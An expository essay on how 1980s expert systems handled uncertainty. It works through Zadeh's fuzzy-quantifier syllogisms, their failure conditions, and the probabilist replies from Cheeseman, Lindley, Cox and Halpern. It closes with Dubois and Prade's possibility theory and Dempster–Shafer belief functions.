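In *The role of fuzzy logic in the management of uncertainty in expert systems* (1983), Zadeh proposed that a program should keep the vague words in its rules, attach a fuzzy set to each, and derive its conclusions by solving an optimisation problem. The paper soon attracted followers among fuzzy set researchers. Gupta, Kandel and colleagues (1985) credit it with inspiring *Approximate Reasoning in Expert Systems*, their volume of fifty articles.

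### The faults Zadeh found

Zadeh wanted expert systems to represent the vagueness of predicates, quantifiers and probabilities. Suppose an expert says that if a patient has a high fever and a severe headache, then meningitis is likely. The predicates "high" and "severe" have no sharp boundaries. Neither does the probability "likely", since few doctors could say whether they meant 0.6 or 0.7. Another expert might say that most patients with these symptoms have meningitis, and the quantifier "most" is also vague. MYCIN's team would have stored one exact number for the rule and asked the doctor whether the fever was high.

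In a foreword to the 1985 volume, Zadeh raised the problem of partial matching, in which the facts of a case fit no rule exactly but partly fit two or more rules that may conflict. He doubted that ordinary logic and probability could determine how to apply such rules, and proposed the compositional rule of inference instead.

The foreword also criticised assumptions of independence. Without an assumption about how p and q are related, builders can calculate only a range for the certainty of "p and q" from the certainties of p and q. If p has a probability of 0.8 and q has 0.7, "p and q" can have any probability from 0.5 to 0.7. The builders of MYCIN and PROSPECTOR obtained single numbers by assuming independence. Zadeh objected that such assumptions were hard to check in practice, which left the final conclusion in doubt. Clancey had found the same weakness in MYCIN with the umbrella example.

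### Rules as statements about proportions

Zadeh's standard form for rules was "Q As are Bs", where Q is a number or a vague quantifier such as "most". In *Syllogistic Reasoning as a Basis for Combination of Evidence in Expert Systems* (1985), he interprets Q as the conditional probability of B given A. The rule about meningitis becomes "most patients with a high fever and a severe headache have meningitis". This interpretation fits Heckerman's account of the numbers that MYCIN's experts had actually supplied.

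People often state everyday knowledge without a quantifier such as "most". In *A Computational Theory of Dispositions* (1984), Zadeh called a statement that is mostly but not always true a "disposition". Examples are "birds can fly" and "smoking is addictive". Before a program can use a disposition, someone has to restore the missing quantifier, which turns "birds can fly" into "most birds can fly".

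There can be more than one way to restore the missing quantifiers. "Young men like young women" might mean that most young men like most young women, or that most young men like mostly young women. Suppose a man knows a hundred young women and likes nine of them, along with one older woman. Nine of the ten women he likes are young, so he likes mostly young women, but he does not like most young women. Zadeh thought the "mostly" reading more likely.

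Restoration can also lose part of the meaning. Zadeh restored "overeating causes obesity" as "most of those who overeat are obese". He added that this was only one of many possible readings and that he was not prescribing how to interpret causality. The restored statement would be just as true if obesity made people overeat.

### Counting with degrees

"Most of those who overeat are obese" describes a proportion, but both groups are fuzzy, so we cannot just count their members. Zadeh's solution was the sigma-count, which adds up degrees of membership. The proportion of As that are Bs is the sigma-count of "A and B" divided by the sigma-count of A, where each member's degree of membership in "A and B" is the smaller of its degrees in A and in B. Here is an example with an invented group of five people.

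| Person | Overeats | Obese | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Ben | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Carol | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Dan | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Eve | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Sigma-count | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.4 |

The proportion is 2.4 ÷ 3.0 = 0.8. The last step is to compare this with "most", which Zadeh treated as a fuzzy number, meaning a fuzzy set of proportions. Suppose "most" fits proportions of 0.8 or more to degree 1 and proportions of 0.6 or less to degree 0, with the degree rising linearly between them. Then the statement fits this group to degree 1. A proportion of 0.7 would give a degree of 0.5.

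An expert who states a rule has not counted anyone, so the proportion is unknown. The calculation starts instead from the word "most", which limits the possible values of the proportion, just as "John is young" limits the possible values of John's age. A proportion of 0.8 is fully possible, 0.7 is possible to degree 0.5, and 0.5 is impossible.

Under the sigma-count, ten people who are each young to degree 0.1 count as one young person. Zadeh recognised this problem and allowed a program to ignore degrees below a threshold, but the threshold brings back the kind of sharp cutoff that had caused trouble in MYCIN.

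The comparison with conditional probability has another weakness. The table also gives the proportion of overeaters who are *not* obese. Ann is not obese to degree 0.1, Ben to 0.3, and so on, which gives 1.6 ÷ 3.0 = 0.53. The two proportions add up to 1.33, whereas the probabilities of "obese" and "not obese" must add up to 1. Sigma-counts behave like probabilities when the sets have sharp boundaries, but not always when they are fuzzy.

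### "Most" multiplied by "most"

A syllogism is an argument that draws a conclusion from two premises, such as "all Greeks are human, and all humans are mortal, so all Greeks are mortal". Zadeh devised syllogisms for vague quantifiers. The chaining syllogism corresponds to a chain of rules in an expert system, and Zadeh illustrated it with students:

Most students are undergraduates.

Most undergraduates are young.

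Therefore at least "most squared" of students are young.

"Most squared" is the fuzzy number "most" multiplied by itself. To see why we multiply, suppose that "most" means exactly 0.8 and there are 1,000 students. Then 800 of them are undergraduates, and 640 of those are young. The other 200 students may or may not be young, so the proportion of young students is between 0.64 and 0.84.

If "most" is a fuzzy number, we need the possibility of each proportion. The general method, which the 1983 paper applies to all inference, is to find the combination of premises that best supports each possible conclusion. For example, the proportion 0.49 is the product of 0.7 and 0.7, and 0.7 fits "most" to degree 0.5. It is also roughly the product of 0.8 and 0.61, but 0.61 hardly fits "most" at all. We score each pair by its lower degree and keep the best score, which here is 0.5.

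| Proportion | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fits "most" | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Fits "most squared" | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

Finding the highest score of any pair whose product is 0.49 is an optimisation problem. It is nonlinear because the condition multiplies two unknowns. The result is a fuzzy certainty, which assigns a degree to every proportion instead of giving one number such as MYCIN's 0.48.

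The conclusion weakens quickly as the chain grows. If "most" means 0.8, the guaranteed proportion is 0.51 with three premises and 0.41 with four, which is too low to be called "most". This weakening is appropriate because exceptions can accumulate at every step.

### When the chain breaks

Zadeh's chaining syllogism has a condition, which is that every B must be an A. The example satisfies it, since all undergraduates are students. The following argument does not:

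Most patients with meningitis have a headache.

Most people with a headache have nothing seriously wrong with them.

Therefore at least "most squared" of patients with meningitis have nothing seriously wrong with them.

Suppose that 8 of 10 patients with meningitis have a headache. These 8 are among 1,000 people with headaches, 800 of whom have nothing seriously wrong. Both premises are true if "most" means 80 per cent, but all 8 patients are among the other 200. By the syllogism, at least 64 per cent of patients with meningitis would not be seriously ill, but the true figure is zero. The condition fails because most people with headaches do not have meningitis.

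Amarger, Dubois and Prade (1991) show in *Constraint Propagation with Imprecise Conditional Probabilities* that, unless all Bs are Cs, the two premises alone allow the proportion of As that are Cs to be anything from 0 to 1. *Probability propagation rules for Aristotelian syllogisms* (2020) proves that any three values for the two premises and the conclusion are consistent. Even 1, 1 and 0 are consistent if the As make up a zero share of the Bs, as a single point does of a line.

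To get a useful limit, we also need the reverse proportion, the share of Bs that are As. Amarger and colleagues give the exact lower limit, which is 0 when the formula comes out negative:

P(C given A) ≥ P(B given A) × (1 − (1 − P(C given B)) ÷ P(A given B))

In the student example, a fifth of the undergraduates are not young. In the worst case, all the Bs that are not Cs are As. If only half the Bs are As, they could then make up two-fifths of the Bs that are As, instead of one-fifth. With both premises at 0.8, the guaranteed proportion falls as follows.

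| Share of Bs that are As | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.2 or less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed share of As that are Cs | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0 |

Amarger and colleagues mention that the product 0.64 can also be justified as a lower limit by assuming that, once we know something is a B, learning that it is also an A makes no difference to whether it is a C. Zadeh had criticised such independence assumptions because builders could seldom check them.

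Zadeh's condition is easier to check, but a diagnostic program can seldom satisfy it. It holds when a chain moves from a class to a smaller class within it. MYCIN's rule about Enterobacteriaceae satisfies it because all members of that family are rod-shaped and gram-negative and can grow in oxygen. A rule that leads from a symptom to a disease satisfies it only if everyone with the disease has the symptom. The meningitis example would satisfy it only if everyone with a headache had meningitis.

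Zadeh also offered a version without this condition. It assumes that a quantified statement can be reversed, so that "most American cars are big" is equivalent to "most big cars are American". Zadeh described this equivalence as approximate. Under this assumption, the guaranteed proportion is the sum of the two proportions minus 1, or 0.6 when both are 0.8. The formula of Amarger and colleagues also gives 0.6 if the reverse proportion is 0.8. But the reversal is not generally valid: eight in ten patients with meningitis had a headache, while 8 in 1,000 people with a headache had meningitis. Converting one proportion into the other requires Bayes' theorem and the prior probabilities.

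### Six ways to combine evidence

Zadeh claimed in 1985 that six syllogisms were enough to calculate the certainty of any hypothesis in an expert system. They cover chaining and the use of "and" and "or" in the premises (antecedents) and conclusions (consequents) of rules. The last column of the table gives the exact limits when both proportions are 0.8 and the sets have sharp boundaries.

| Syllogism | Premises | Proportion sought | Result |
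|---|---|---|---|
| Intersection/product | As that are B; "A and B"s that are C | As that are both B and C | 0.64 |
| Chaining | As that are B; Bs that are C, where all Bs are As | As that are C | 0.64 to 0.84 |
| Consequent conjunction | As that are B; As that are C | As that are both B and C | 0.6 to 0.8 |
| Consequent disjunction | As that are B; As that are C | As that are B or C | 0.8 to 1 |
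| Antecedent conjunction | As that are C; Bs that are C | "A and B"s that are C | 0 to 1 |
| Antecedent disjunction | As that are C; Bs that are C | "A or B"s that are C | 0.67 to 0.89 |

The intersection/product syllogism is the product rule of probability theory. If 0.8 of students are young and 0.8 of young students are single, then 0.64 of students are young and single. The rule also holds exactly for sigma-counts, because the sigma-count of "A and B" is the numerator of one proportion and the denominator of the other, so it cancels when the two are multiplied. Zadeh derived the chaining syllogism from this rule. In that syllogism every B is an A, so "A and B" is the same as B, and anything that is both B and C is C.

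Consequent conjunction allows a wider range. From "students are young" and "students are single", Zadeh concluded that students are single and young, with a restored quantifier between 0.6 and 0.8 when "most" is 0.8. A proportion of 0.6 does not count as "most" on the curve used above. Each additional statement of this kind lowers the guaranteed proportion by another 0.2, until it reaches zero with the fifth statement.

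Zadeh compared the six syllogisms with the rules for combining evidence in MYCIN and PROSPECTOR. Multiplying two certainty factors of 0.8 gives 0.64. The chaining syllogism gives the same number, but only as a lower bound and only under a certain condition. For "and", both programs took the smaller of the two values, which is 0.8 here. This is the top of the range that the consequent conjunction syllogism allows, so the programs always gave the highest possible value.

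Antecedent conjunction matters most for diagnosis, because it covers two findings that point to the same disease. Suppose that 8 of 10 patients with a rash have the disease, as do 8 of 10 patients with a fever, and that two patients have both symptoms. Those two could both have the disease, or they could be the two in each group who do not, so the proportion with the disease among them could be 1 or 0. The separate proportions therefore do not constrain the proportion among patients with both symptoms.

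MYCIN would combine two certainty factors of 0.8 into 0.96. PROSPECTOR's method, with the same two proportions, needs the prior probability of the disease and assumes conditional independence. The answer is 0.98 if the prior is 0.2, 0.94 if it is 0.5, and 0.64 if it is 0.9. (In the last case each finding counts against the disease, because it is less common among patients with the finding than among patients in general.)

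Zadeh was right that conclusions based on independence assumptions are doubtful, but the weakness in his objection is that a program cannot combine two symptoms without those assumptions. A vague quantifier does not help, because the program lacks information about patients who have both symptoms.

The 1985 paper also connects the syllogisms with Dempster–Shafer theory, which gives a hypothesis lower and upper limits of belief instead of a single probability. MYCIN's developers had become interested in the same theory, and *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* describes several aspects of the certainty-factor model as special cases of it.

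### What a user would have had to supply

A builder who adopted the proposal would have needed a membership function for every vague word. A common shortcut is to draw each function as a trapezoid, which takes four numbers. The invented rule about meningitis would then need twelve numbers, four each for "high", "severe" and "likely", where MYCIN used one. The total work would be less than this suggests, because every rule that mentions a high fever could share the same function.

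The chaining syllogism also requires the builder to know that every B is an A. Where that is false, the formula of Amarger and colleagues requires the expert to give two proportions for each rule, the proportion of As that are Bs and the proportion of Bs that are As, but the program needs no prior probabilities. MYCIN's team had already decided against asking for two numbers per rule.

The curve chosen for a word such as "most" can change a conclusion. Zadeh considered the denial of "birds can fly", which he read as "most birds can fly". If the curve for "most" rises between 0.6 and 0.8, the denial means only that at least 20 to 40 per cent of birds cannot fly. Zadeh pointed out that it means "most birds cannot fly" only if "most" means roughly half or more. An expert asked to draw the curve would have no reason to foresee this effect.

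Zadeh described the method as computationally efficient, which is true when a program applies the syllogisms to two premises at a time. An exact calculation for a whole network of rules takes much more computation. Amarger and colleagues explain that the program must search over the probabilities of all 2ⁿ combinations of n yes-or-no statements, once for the lowest value of the conclusion and once for the highest. They therefore proposed a few simple rules, each applied to a small part of the network. These rules give correct limits, though sometimes wider than the exact ones, and make the reasoning easier for a user to follow.

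### The reply from MYCIN's team

Buchanan and Shortliffe discussed fuzzy logic in a single footnote to *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, which cites Zadeh's 1978 paper on possibility, not the 1983 proposal. The footnote concerns the question about an "adequate" dose, which a doctor could answer with "Yes (0.7)". They wrote that with fuzzy logic the program would instead match a possibility distribution for the doctor's understanding of "adequate" against another for the rule writer's, and they called this "an unnecessary layer of detail".

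This was a good reply for MYCIN. If the program measures the match by the highest degree at which the two curves overlap, as the minimum-operator method does, the result is 1 whenever the doctor and the rule writer both regard the same dose as fully adequate, however much they disagree about the others. The two curves would then have given the program less information than the doctor's 0.7. Clancey and Cooper's rounding experiment also supports the reply, since it suggests that finer detail would seldom have changed MYCIN's prescriptions.

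MYCIN could have used fuzzy sets in a simpler way, which the footnote does not consider, by asking for the dose in grams and grading it with the rule writer's curve. This needs only one curve and applies the same standard to every patient. With answers such as "Yes (0.7)", each doctor applies a personal standard, so two doctors can give different answers about the same dose. Buchanan and Shortliffe knew that the user and the rule writer might understand a word differently. They encouraged rule writers to anticipate ambiguities and supply an explanation, which MYCIN printed when the doctor typed a question mark, but they admitted that this was not guaranteed to remove the ambiguity.

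Their reply also leaves out the vagueness of the rules' strengths, which was the subject of Zadeh's work on quantifiers. They conceded that some rule writers could have said something like "I am about 90% certain that this strength of association is 0.5", and that certainty factors could not represent such a remark, whereas a fuzzy quantifier such as "about 0.5" can. They argued that a rule writer capable of such precision would usually have the prior and posterior probabilities and would not need a one-number method. This is doubtful, because a doctor can be unsure of a number without having any better data.

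### Later criticism of the syllogisms

A general theory of syllogisms should include the classical ones as special cases. Pereira-Fariña, Díaz-Hermida and Bugarín (2013), in *On the analysis of set-based fuzzy quantified reasoning using classical syllogistics*, tested whether this holds for Zadeh's syllogisms and for the interval method developed by Dubois, Prade and others, which uses the formula for the lower limit given above. Classical logic has 24 valid forms of syllogism with the quantifiers "all", "none", "some" and "not all". Only six arrange their terms as a chain of rules does, so neither method can represent the other 18.

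| Method | Classical forms reproduced (out of 6) |
|---|---|
| Zadeh's chaining syllogism | 0 |
| Zadeh's reversible version | 1 |
| Interval method | 6 |

The chaining syllogism fails even in the example of the Greeks, where A is "Greeks" and B is "human beings". Its condition that every B is an A would require all human beings to be Greeks. The reversible version works with "some", because "some As are Bs" implies "some Bs are As".

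The chaining syllogism is better than it looks from the count of zero. Its condition prevents a program from drawing many valid conclusions, but any conclusion it allows is correct, and in an expert system missing a valid conclusion is a much smaller fault than drawing a false one. The danger is that builders will forget the condition and simply multiply the proportions. In an example from Pereira-Fariña and colleagues, at least 85 per cent of students are young, at least 90 per cent of young people are single, and at least a quarter of young people are students. Multiplying the first two figures gives a minimum of 76.5 per cent of students who are single, but the interval method guarantees only 51 per cent.

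Another difficulty is that Zadeh's six syllogisms all end in a proportion, whereas a doctor needs a conclusion about one patient. *A Logic for Qualified Syllogisms* (Schwartz, 2013) summarises a formal logic, first published in 1997, for arguments that go from a proportion to a conclusion about an individual. For example, most birds can fly and Tweety is a bird, so it is likely that Tweety can fly.

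Amarger and colleagues treat an individual as a typical member of its class. Zadeh had defined a thing in 1984 as typical of a class if it belongs to the class to a high degree and most members of the class are similar to it. A program that applied this definition to a patient would need a degree of similarity between that patient and every other patient.

When more information about an individual arrives, Amarger and colleagues move the individual to a narrower class. A patient with a headache who also turns out to have a stiff neck is no longer a typical person with a headache. The program then needs the proportion of people with both symptoms who have meningitis, which could be anywhere from 0 to 1 given only the proportions for each symptom separately.

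## Must degrees of belief be probabilities?

MYCIN, PROSPECTOR and Zadeh's syllogisms each used different rules for calculating with uncertainty. In the mid-1980s several advocates of probability argued that the designers had never been free to choose their own rules, because sensible degrees of belief must obey the laws of probability. The bluntest was Peter Cheeseman of SRI International, where PROSPECTOR's designers had worked. *In Defense of Probability* (Cheeseman, 1985) called the new schemes "at best unnecessary and at worst misleading".

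### Belief instead of frequency

Cheeseman argued that the inventors of certainty factors, fuzzy logic and similar schemes were trying to escape difficulties that arise only if probability is defined as a frequency, the number of times something happened divided by the number of times it could have happened. Under that definition, if no earlier patient had the same combination of symptoms, the probability of infection is undefined. If there was one such patient, who was infected, the probability for the next is 1. Cheeseman defended the subjectivist view, under which two doctors with different evidence can give different probabilities without contradicting each other.

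Cheeseman also explained why MYCIN's expert had accepted 0.7 for streptococcus but not 0.3 for "not streptococcus". He supposed that the prior probability of streptococcus was 0.01. The observations then raise it to 0.7 and lower the probability of "not streptococcus" from 0.99 to 0.3, so they count heavily against "not streptococcus". The explanation is convincing, and it agrees with the 1975 definition of the certainty factor, which also measures change from a prior. MYCIN's builders went wrong later, when they left the priors out of the calculation.

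Cheeseman also advised builders who lacked numbers to use the principle of maximum entropy, which selects the most evenly spread distribution that fits what we know. If we know that a die is loaded but not which face it favours, we should still give a six a probability of 1/6. The principle implies conditional independence when we know nothing about how findings interact. If the resulting predictions fail, we have learned that some information was missing, and we should add it.

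That is a reasonable way to start, but as in Clancey's umbrella example, the builder has a bad answer until somebody notices the interaction. Cheeseman's claim about frequencies is also too sweeping. PROSPECTOR's designers had used subjective probabilities since 1976 and still had to bend their interpolation lines, because experts' beliefs contradicted one another.

### A bet that always loses

A common argument that degrees of belief must be probabilities uses betting, and Walley (1996) sets it out in *Measures of uncertainty in expert systems*. A person's degree of belief in a statement is the price at which they would either buy or sell a ticket that pays 1 if the statement is true. The person accepts any combination of bets at those prices. No sensible person should accept a combination that is certain to lose money, and beliefs that avoid such a loss have to obey the ordinary laws of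 probability.

Suppose someone believes to degree 0.6 that it will rain tomorrow and to degree 0.5 that the train will be late, and uses the minimum rule, which gives "A and B" the lower of the two degrees. "Rain and a late train" then gets 0.5. "The train will be on time" also has degree 0.5, so "rain and a punctual train" gets 0.5 too. An opponent offers to trade tickets that each pay 100 dollars if the named event happens. The believer buys a ticket on each combination for 50 dollars and sells the opponent a ticket on rain for 60 dollars.

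| Tomorrow | Net price paid | Winnings from the two tickets | Owed on the rain ticket | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain, train late | −40 | +100 | −100 | −40 |
| Rain, train on time | −40 | +100 | −100 | −40 |
| No rain | −40 | 0 | 0 | −40 |

The believer loses 40 dollars whatever happens. If it rains, the train is either late or on time, so the two combinations together amount to "rain" and should cost 60 dollars, not 100. The loss comes from applying the minimum to both combinations. A degree of 0.5 for rain and a late train would be right if the train were late only on rainy days, but rain and a punctual train would then have to be 0.1.

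PROSPECTOR took the minimum of probabilities in this way, and Walley notes that its rules can produce incoherent probabilities, meaning that someone who bet according to them could be made to lose whatever happened. A company that drills on the program's advice is in much the same position as a bettor. Certainty factors are harder to criticize on these grounds because they were not meant as betting prices. Fuzzy degrees are harder still, because even if we know that Mary is 30, we can't settle a bet on whether she is young.

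### Scoring rules and Lindley's challenge

The statistician Dennis Lindley relied on scoring rules, which penalise a stated belief according to its distance from the truth. Under the quadratic rule, a belief of 0.6 in a statement receives a penalty of (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16 if the statement is true and 0.6² = 0.36 if it is false. For rain and both combinations, the next table compares the penalties for the minimum-rule beliefs of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5 with those for 0.7, 0.35 and 0.35, which obey probability theory.

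| Tomorrow | Penalty, minimum rule | Penalty, probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | 0.66 | 0.635 |
| No rain | 0.86 | 0.735 |

The probabilities score better in every case, so the believer could have improved the score without knowing anything about the weather. According to Henrion's *Should we use Probability in Uncertain Inference Systems?* (1986), Lindley proved in 1982 that any single-number measure of uncertainty either scores worse than probability or is probability on another scale.

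Lindley (1987), in *The Probability Approach to the Treatment of Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence*, turned this into a challenge, claiming that probability could do anything another method could do, and do it better. He gave examples using fuzzy logic and belief functions. Where scoring rules apply, the challenge is very hard to meet. But the rules apply only to statements that turn out true or false, and they don't measure the work of obtaining the numbers. When people supplied the numbers in the experiment by Vaughan and colleagues, fuzzy sets and simplified probability were among the more accurate methods.

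### Cox's theorem

A 1946 theorem by the physicist R. T. Cox does not rely on bets or scores. Horvitz, Heckerman and Langlotz restated it for AI researchers in *A Framework for Comparing Alternative Formalisms for Plausible Reasoning* (1986) as seven properties that a measure of belief should have, and used them to identify where each rival formalism departed from probability.

| Property | What it requires | Who gives it up |
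|---|---|---|
| Clarity | Every statement is exact enough to be true or false | Zadeh's fuzzy logic |
| Scalar continuity | One number, varying continuously, expresses a degree of belief | Dempster–Shafer theory |
| Completeness | Every well-defined statement can have a degree of belief | Dempster–Shafer theory |
| Context dependency | Belief in one statement can depend on belief in others | Nobody named |
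| Hypothetical conditioning | Belief in A, and in B if A is true, determine belief in "A and B" | Fuzzy logic that takes the minimum of two beliefs |
| Complementarity | Belief in A determines belief in "not A", which falls as belief in A rises | Dempster–Shafer theory |
| Consistency | Equivalent statements have equal degrees of belief | Nobody named |

Horvitz and colleagues treat the loss of completeness as Dempster–Shafer theory's basic departure from probability, and the other two departures as consequences of it. MYCIN does not appear because its original model contradicted itself and Heckerman's repaired version is a special case of probability.

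The theorem states that any measure with all seven properties is either a probability or a probability expressed on another scale, such as odds. The main step concerns three statements, A, B and C, joined by "and". Combining A with B and then adding C must give the same degree as combining B with C and then adding A, because both produce the same statement. If the combining function is also smooth enough, it must be multiplication or equivalent to multiplication on another scale.

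The minimum also gives the same result by both routes, but the smoothness condition excludes it. The French fuzzy-set researchers Didier Dubois and Henri Prade constructed a measure in which belief in "A and B" is the minimum of belief in A and belief in B given A. This measure satisfies Cox's two basic requirements, so advocates of probability added that belief in "A and B" must rise whenever either input rises. This is a fair demand. Suppose the chance of a late train if it rains is 0.3, and the chance of rain goes up from 0.5 to 0.9. Under the minimum, "rain and a late train" stays at 0.3, although it has become more likely.

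Cheeseman had called Cox's result the strongest argument for probability. In 1999 Joseph Halpern's *A Counterexample to Theorems of Cox and Fine* showed that it fails when there are only finitely many possibilities, even if the function that combines beliefs is smooth and increasing. The counterexample has twelve possible outcomes with carefully chosen weights, and its measure of belief differs from an ordinary probability distribution by a tiny amount δ. Combining 3/5 with 5/11 gives 3/11, and combining that with 11/19 gives 3/19, as in multiplication. Combining 5/11 with 11/19 first gives 5/19, but combining 3/5 with 5/19 then gives (3 − δ)/19. Because the result depends on the grouping, no change of scale can turn the measure into a probability. Cox's main step does not rule this out because twelve outcomes are too few for the beliefs 3/5, 5/11 and 11/19 to occur together in one chain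 of statements.

Halpern's follow-up, *Cox's Theorem Revisited*, lists ways to rescue the theorem. We can add endless irrelevant statements, such as the results of coin tosses, or require one combining function to work across infinitely many problems. We can also assume that the two routes always agree, as Cox did in 1946. Halpern thought all these repairs rather strong. An expert system has a finite list of diseases, so the theorem does not strictly force its builder to use probabilities. But a measure that differs from probability by δ does not support using certainty factors or the minimum rule.

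*Modeling uncertain and vague knowledge in possibility and evidence theories* (Dubois and Prade, 1988), written partly as a reply to Cheeseman, raised a more damaging objection. If belief in A determines belief in "not A", a single number has to express both how well the evidence supports A and how far it leaves A open. Dubois and Prade wanted to keep these separate. Their dispute with the probabilists is over complementarity, which Cox assumes without proof.

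### Is Mary very young?

Zadeh rejected the property of clarity. In *Is Probability Theory Sufficient for Dealing with Uncertainty in AI: A Negative View*, Zadeh (1985) asked how probability theory could represent "it is very likely that Mary is young", and how anyone could infer from this the likelihood that Mary is not very young. The optimisation method he proposed in 1983 can answer the question, given curves for the words. Let "likely" have the curve used earlier for "most", rising from 0 at a probability of 0.6 to 1 at 0.8, and let "very" square the degrees, as usual.

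Zadeh had defined the probability of a vague event as its average degree of membership. If Mary is equally likely to be 20, which is young to degree 1, or 30, which is young to degree 0.5, the probability that she is young is 0.75. "Very" squares the degrees, giving 1 and 0.25, so the probability that she is very young is 0.625. In general, if the probability of "young" is q, the probability of "very young" is at most q, since squaring never raises a degree, and at least q², since an average of squares is never less than the square of the average. The probability of "not very young" therefore lies between 1 − q and 1 − q², or between 0.2 and 0.36 when q is 0.8. For each possible answer, we look for the value of q that best fits "very likely" among those whose limits include that answer.

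| Likelihood that Mary is not very young | 0.36 or less | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.64 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possibility | 1 | 0.76 | 0.29 | 0.03 | 0 |

The answer is that Mary is probably very young, with a likelihood of "not very young" that is almost certainly below a half.

A probabilist can also answer the question. Cheeseman (1985), in *Probabilistic vs. Fuzzy Reasoning*, set out to solve problems that Zadeh thought probability could not handle, and defined vagueness as "uncertainty about meaning". On this view, a degree of 0.5 at age 30 is the chance that a speaker would call a 30-year-old young, and 0.25 is the chance that the speaker would say "very young". Anyone who says "very young" would also say "young". Suppose that Mary, before we hear anything about her, is equally likely to be 20, 30 or 40, that everyone calls a 20-year-old very young, and that nobody calls a 40-year-old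 young. Then two-thirds of the cases where "young" applies are 20-year-olds, and the other third are 30-year-olds, half of whom are also called very young. So "very young" applies in 5/6 of the cases where "young" does. If we then hear that Mary is very likely young, and "very likely" means 0.9, she is very young with probability 0.9 × 5/6 = 0.75, and not very young with probability 0.25.

If "very likely" could equally well mean 0.8 or 1, instead of exactly 0.9, the answer is still 0.25, because only the average matters. Cheeseman had made this point about decisions in general, where a probability and a distribution over probabilities lead to the same choice. The answer does change with the starting assumption about Mary's age. If she works in an office where, out of every ten people, one is 20, three are 30 and six are 40, the answer rises from 0.25 to 0.37.

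Zadeh was therefore wrong that conventional methods cannot handle the question. His own method does have the advantage of needing no prior distribution of ages and showing how little the sentence determines.

Dubois and Prade accepted Cheeseman's definition of vagueness and showed how close the two sides were. Suppose that half of all speakers use "young" for people up to 25, three in ten for people up to 30, and two in ten for people up to 35. Half of the speakers would then call a 27-year-old young, so the degree of membership at 27 is 0.5. At 32 it is 0.2. With a prior distribution of ages, we can apply Bayes' theorem to these degrees. Without one, Dubois and Prade use the degrees directly as possibilities. The fuzzy set is then a likelihood function, and the two sides disagree about whether to assume a prior when none is known.

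They also corrected a mistake in Cheeseman's attack on possibility theory, which assumed that the possibility of "A and B" is always the lower of the two possibilities. In Zadeh's egg example, it is fully possible that Hans eats an odd number of eggs and fully possible that he eats an even number, but impossible that he does both, so the lower value is only an upper limit. Possibility theory is therefore not truth-functional for uncertain statements, whereas fuzzy logic is truth-functional for vague ones, a property that Charles Elkan attacked with a theorem in the 1990s.

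Defining vagueness as uncertainty about meaning remains open to the objection that there may be no fact about where "young" ends. This makes no difference to a program that only has to work out Mary's age from someone's description. But a controller that has to respond smoothly to a rising temperature is not guessing at anyone's meaning. David Spiegelhalter, a leading Bayesian, conceded in a reply to Saffiotti's survey that probability does not suit every aspect of what people call uncertainty (Clark, Baldwin and colleagues, *Responses to "An AI view of the treatment of uncertainty"*).

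### Horses, coins and ignorance

The other part of the reply to Cheeseman concerned ignorance. Suppose we know nothing about a horse race. Dubois and Prade consider the statements "horse 4 will win" and "a horse with an even number will win". If a probability of 0.5 expresses complete ignorance, both get 0.5. But horse 4 has an even number, so the other even-numbered horses are left with a combined probability of 0, and we have concluded from ignorance alone that none of them can win.

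Probabilists resolve the paradox by counting the horses first. With eight in the race, horse 4 has a probability of 1/8 and the even-numbered horses together have 1/2. Dubois and Prade reply that builders of expert systems often do not know all the alternatives and must add new ones without rebuilding everything. A catch-all entry for "any other horse" is possible, but there is no clear reason to give it the same probability as each named horse.

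Cheeseman gave an example in which the probabilities depend on which possibilities we treat as equally likely. A ship is somewhere in the Atlantic, which is roughly a diamond, widest at the equator. If every square mile is equally likely, the ship is more likely to be at a latitude near the equator than at one near the pole. Suppose the captain then receives an order to sail to a certain latitude, but interference keeps us from hearing which one. Every latitude is then equally likely, so a given square mile near the equator is less likely than one near the pole. Cheeseman concluded that we can learn from real situations which possibilities to treat as equal. In this one we can, because the captain received an order about latitude.

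Dubois and Prade give each statement two numbers, a certainty and a possibility, with the certainty of A equal to 1 minus the possibility of "not A". Complete ignorance is a certainty of 0 and a possibility of 1, whether the statement is about one horse or any group of horses, so the paradox does not arise. Before a coin has ever been tossed, heads has a certainty of 0 and a possibility of 1. After a million tosses, half of them heads, both numbers are 0.5. A single probability would be 0.5 both times, even though we know much more about the coin after the tosses.

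Cheeseman had anticipated this example with a black box that prints digits. The probability that the next digit is 7 is 0.1 at the start, and still 0.1 after 10,000 digits in which all ten have been equally common. But our distribution over that probability narrows, and its standard deviation falls to about 0.003. So a Bayesian program can distinguish ignorance from randomness if it stores this spread. Cheeseman added that the spread matters only when we could gather more evidence before deciding. This is often the case where expert systems are used, since a doctor can usually order another test.

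### Fred's report and the two doctors

Dempster–Shafer theory, which Arthur Dempster began and Glenn Shafer developed in a 1976 book, also has lower and upper numbers, called belief and plausibility. It lets us give weight to a group of possibilities without dividing that weight among them. Horvitz and colleagues discuss Shafer's example of Fred, who reports that the streets are slippery. He speaks truthfully 80 per cent of the time and otherwise says whatever comes to mind. A weight of 0.8 goes to "slippery", and the other 0.2 stays with "slippery or not", because a careless remark is no evidence either way. The belief that the streets are slippery is therefore 0.8, and the plausibility is 1.

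A Bayesian needs two more numbers, the prior probability of slippery streets and the chance that a careless remark happens to be right. If both are 0.5, the answer is 0.9, which is between the two limits. If the prior is 0.1, the answer is 0.5, well below the supposed minimum of 0.8. Where the streets are seldom slippery, Fred's report is a reason to suspect carelessness, so the probability that he was being truthful drops from 0.8 to 0.44, while the belief function leaves it at 0.8. Shafer's calculation is attractive when we have no idea about the streets, but someone who does have an idea must enter it as separate evidence.

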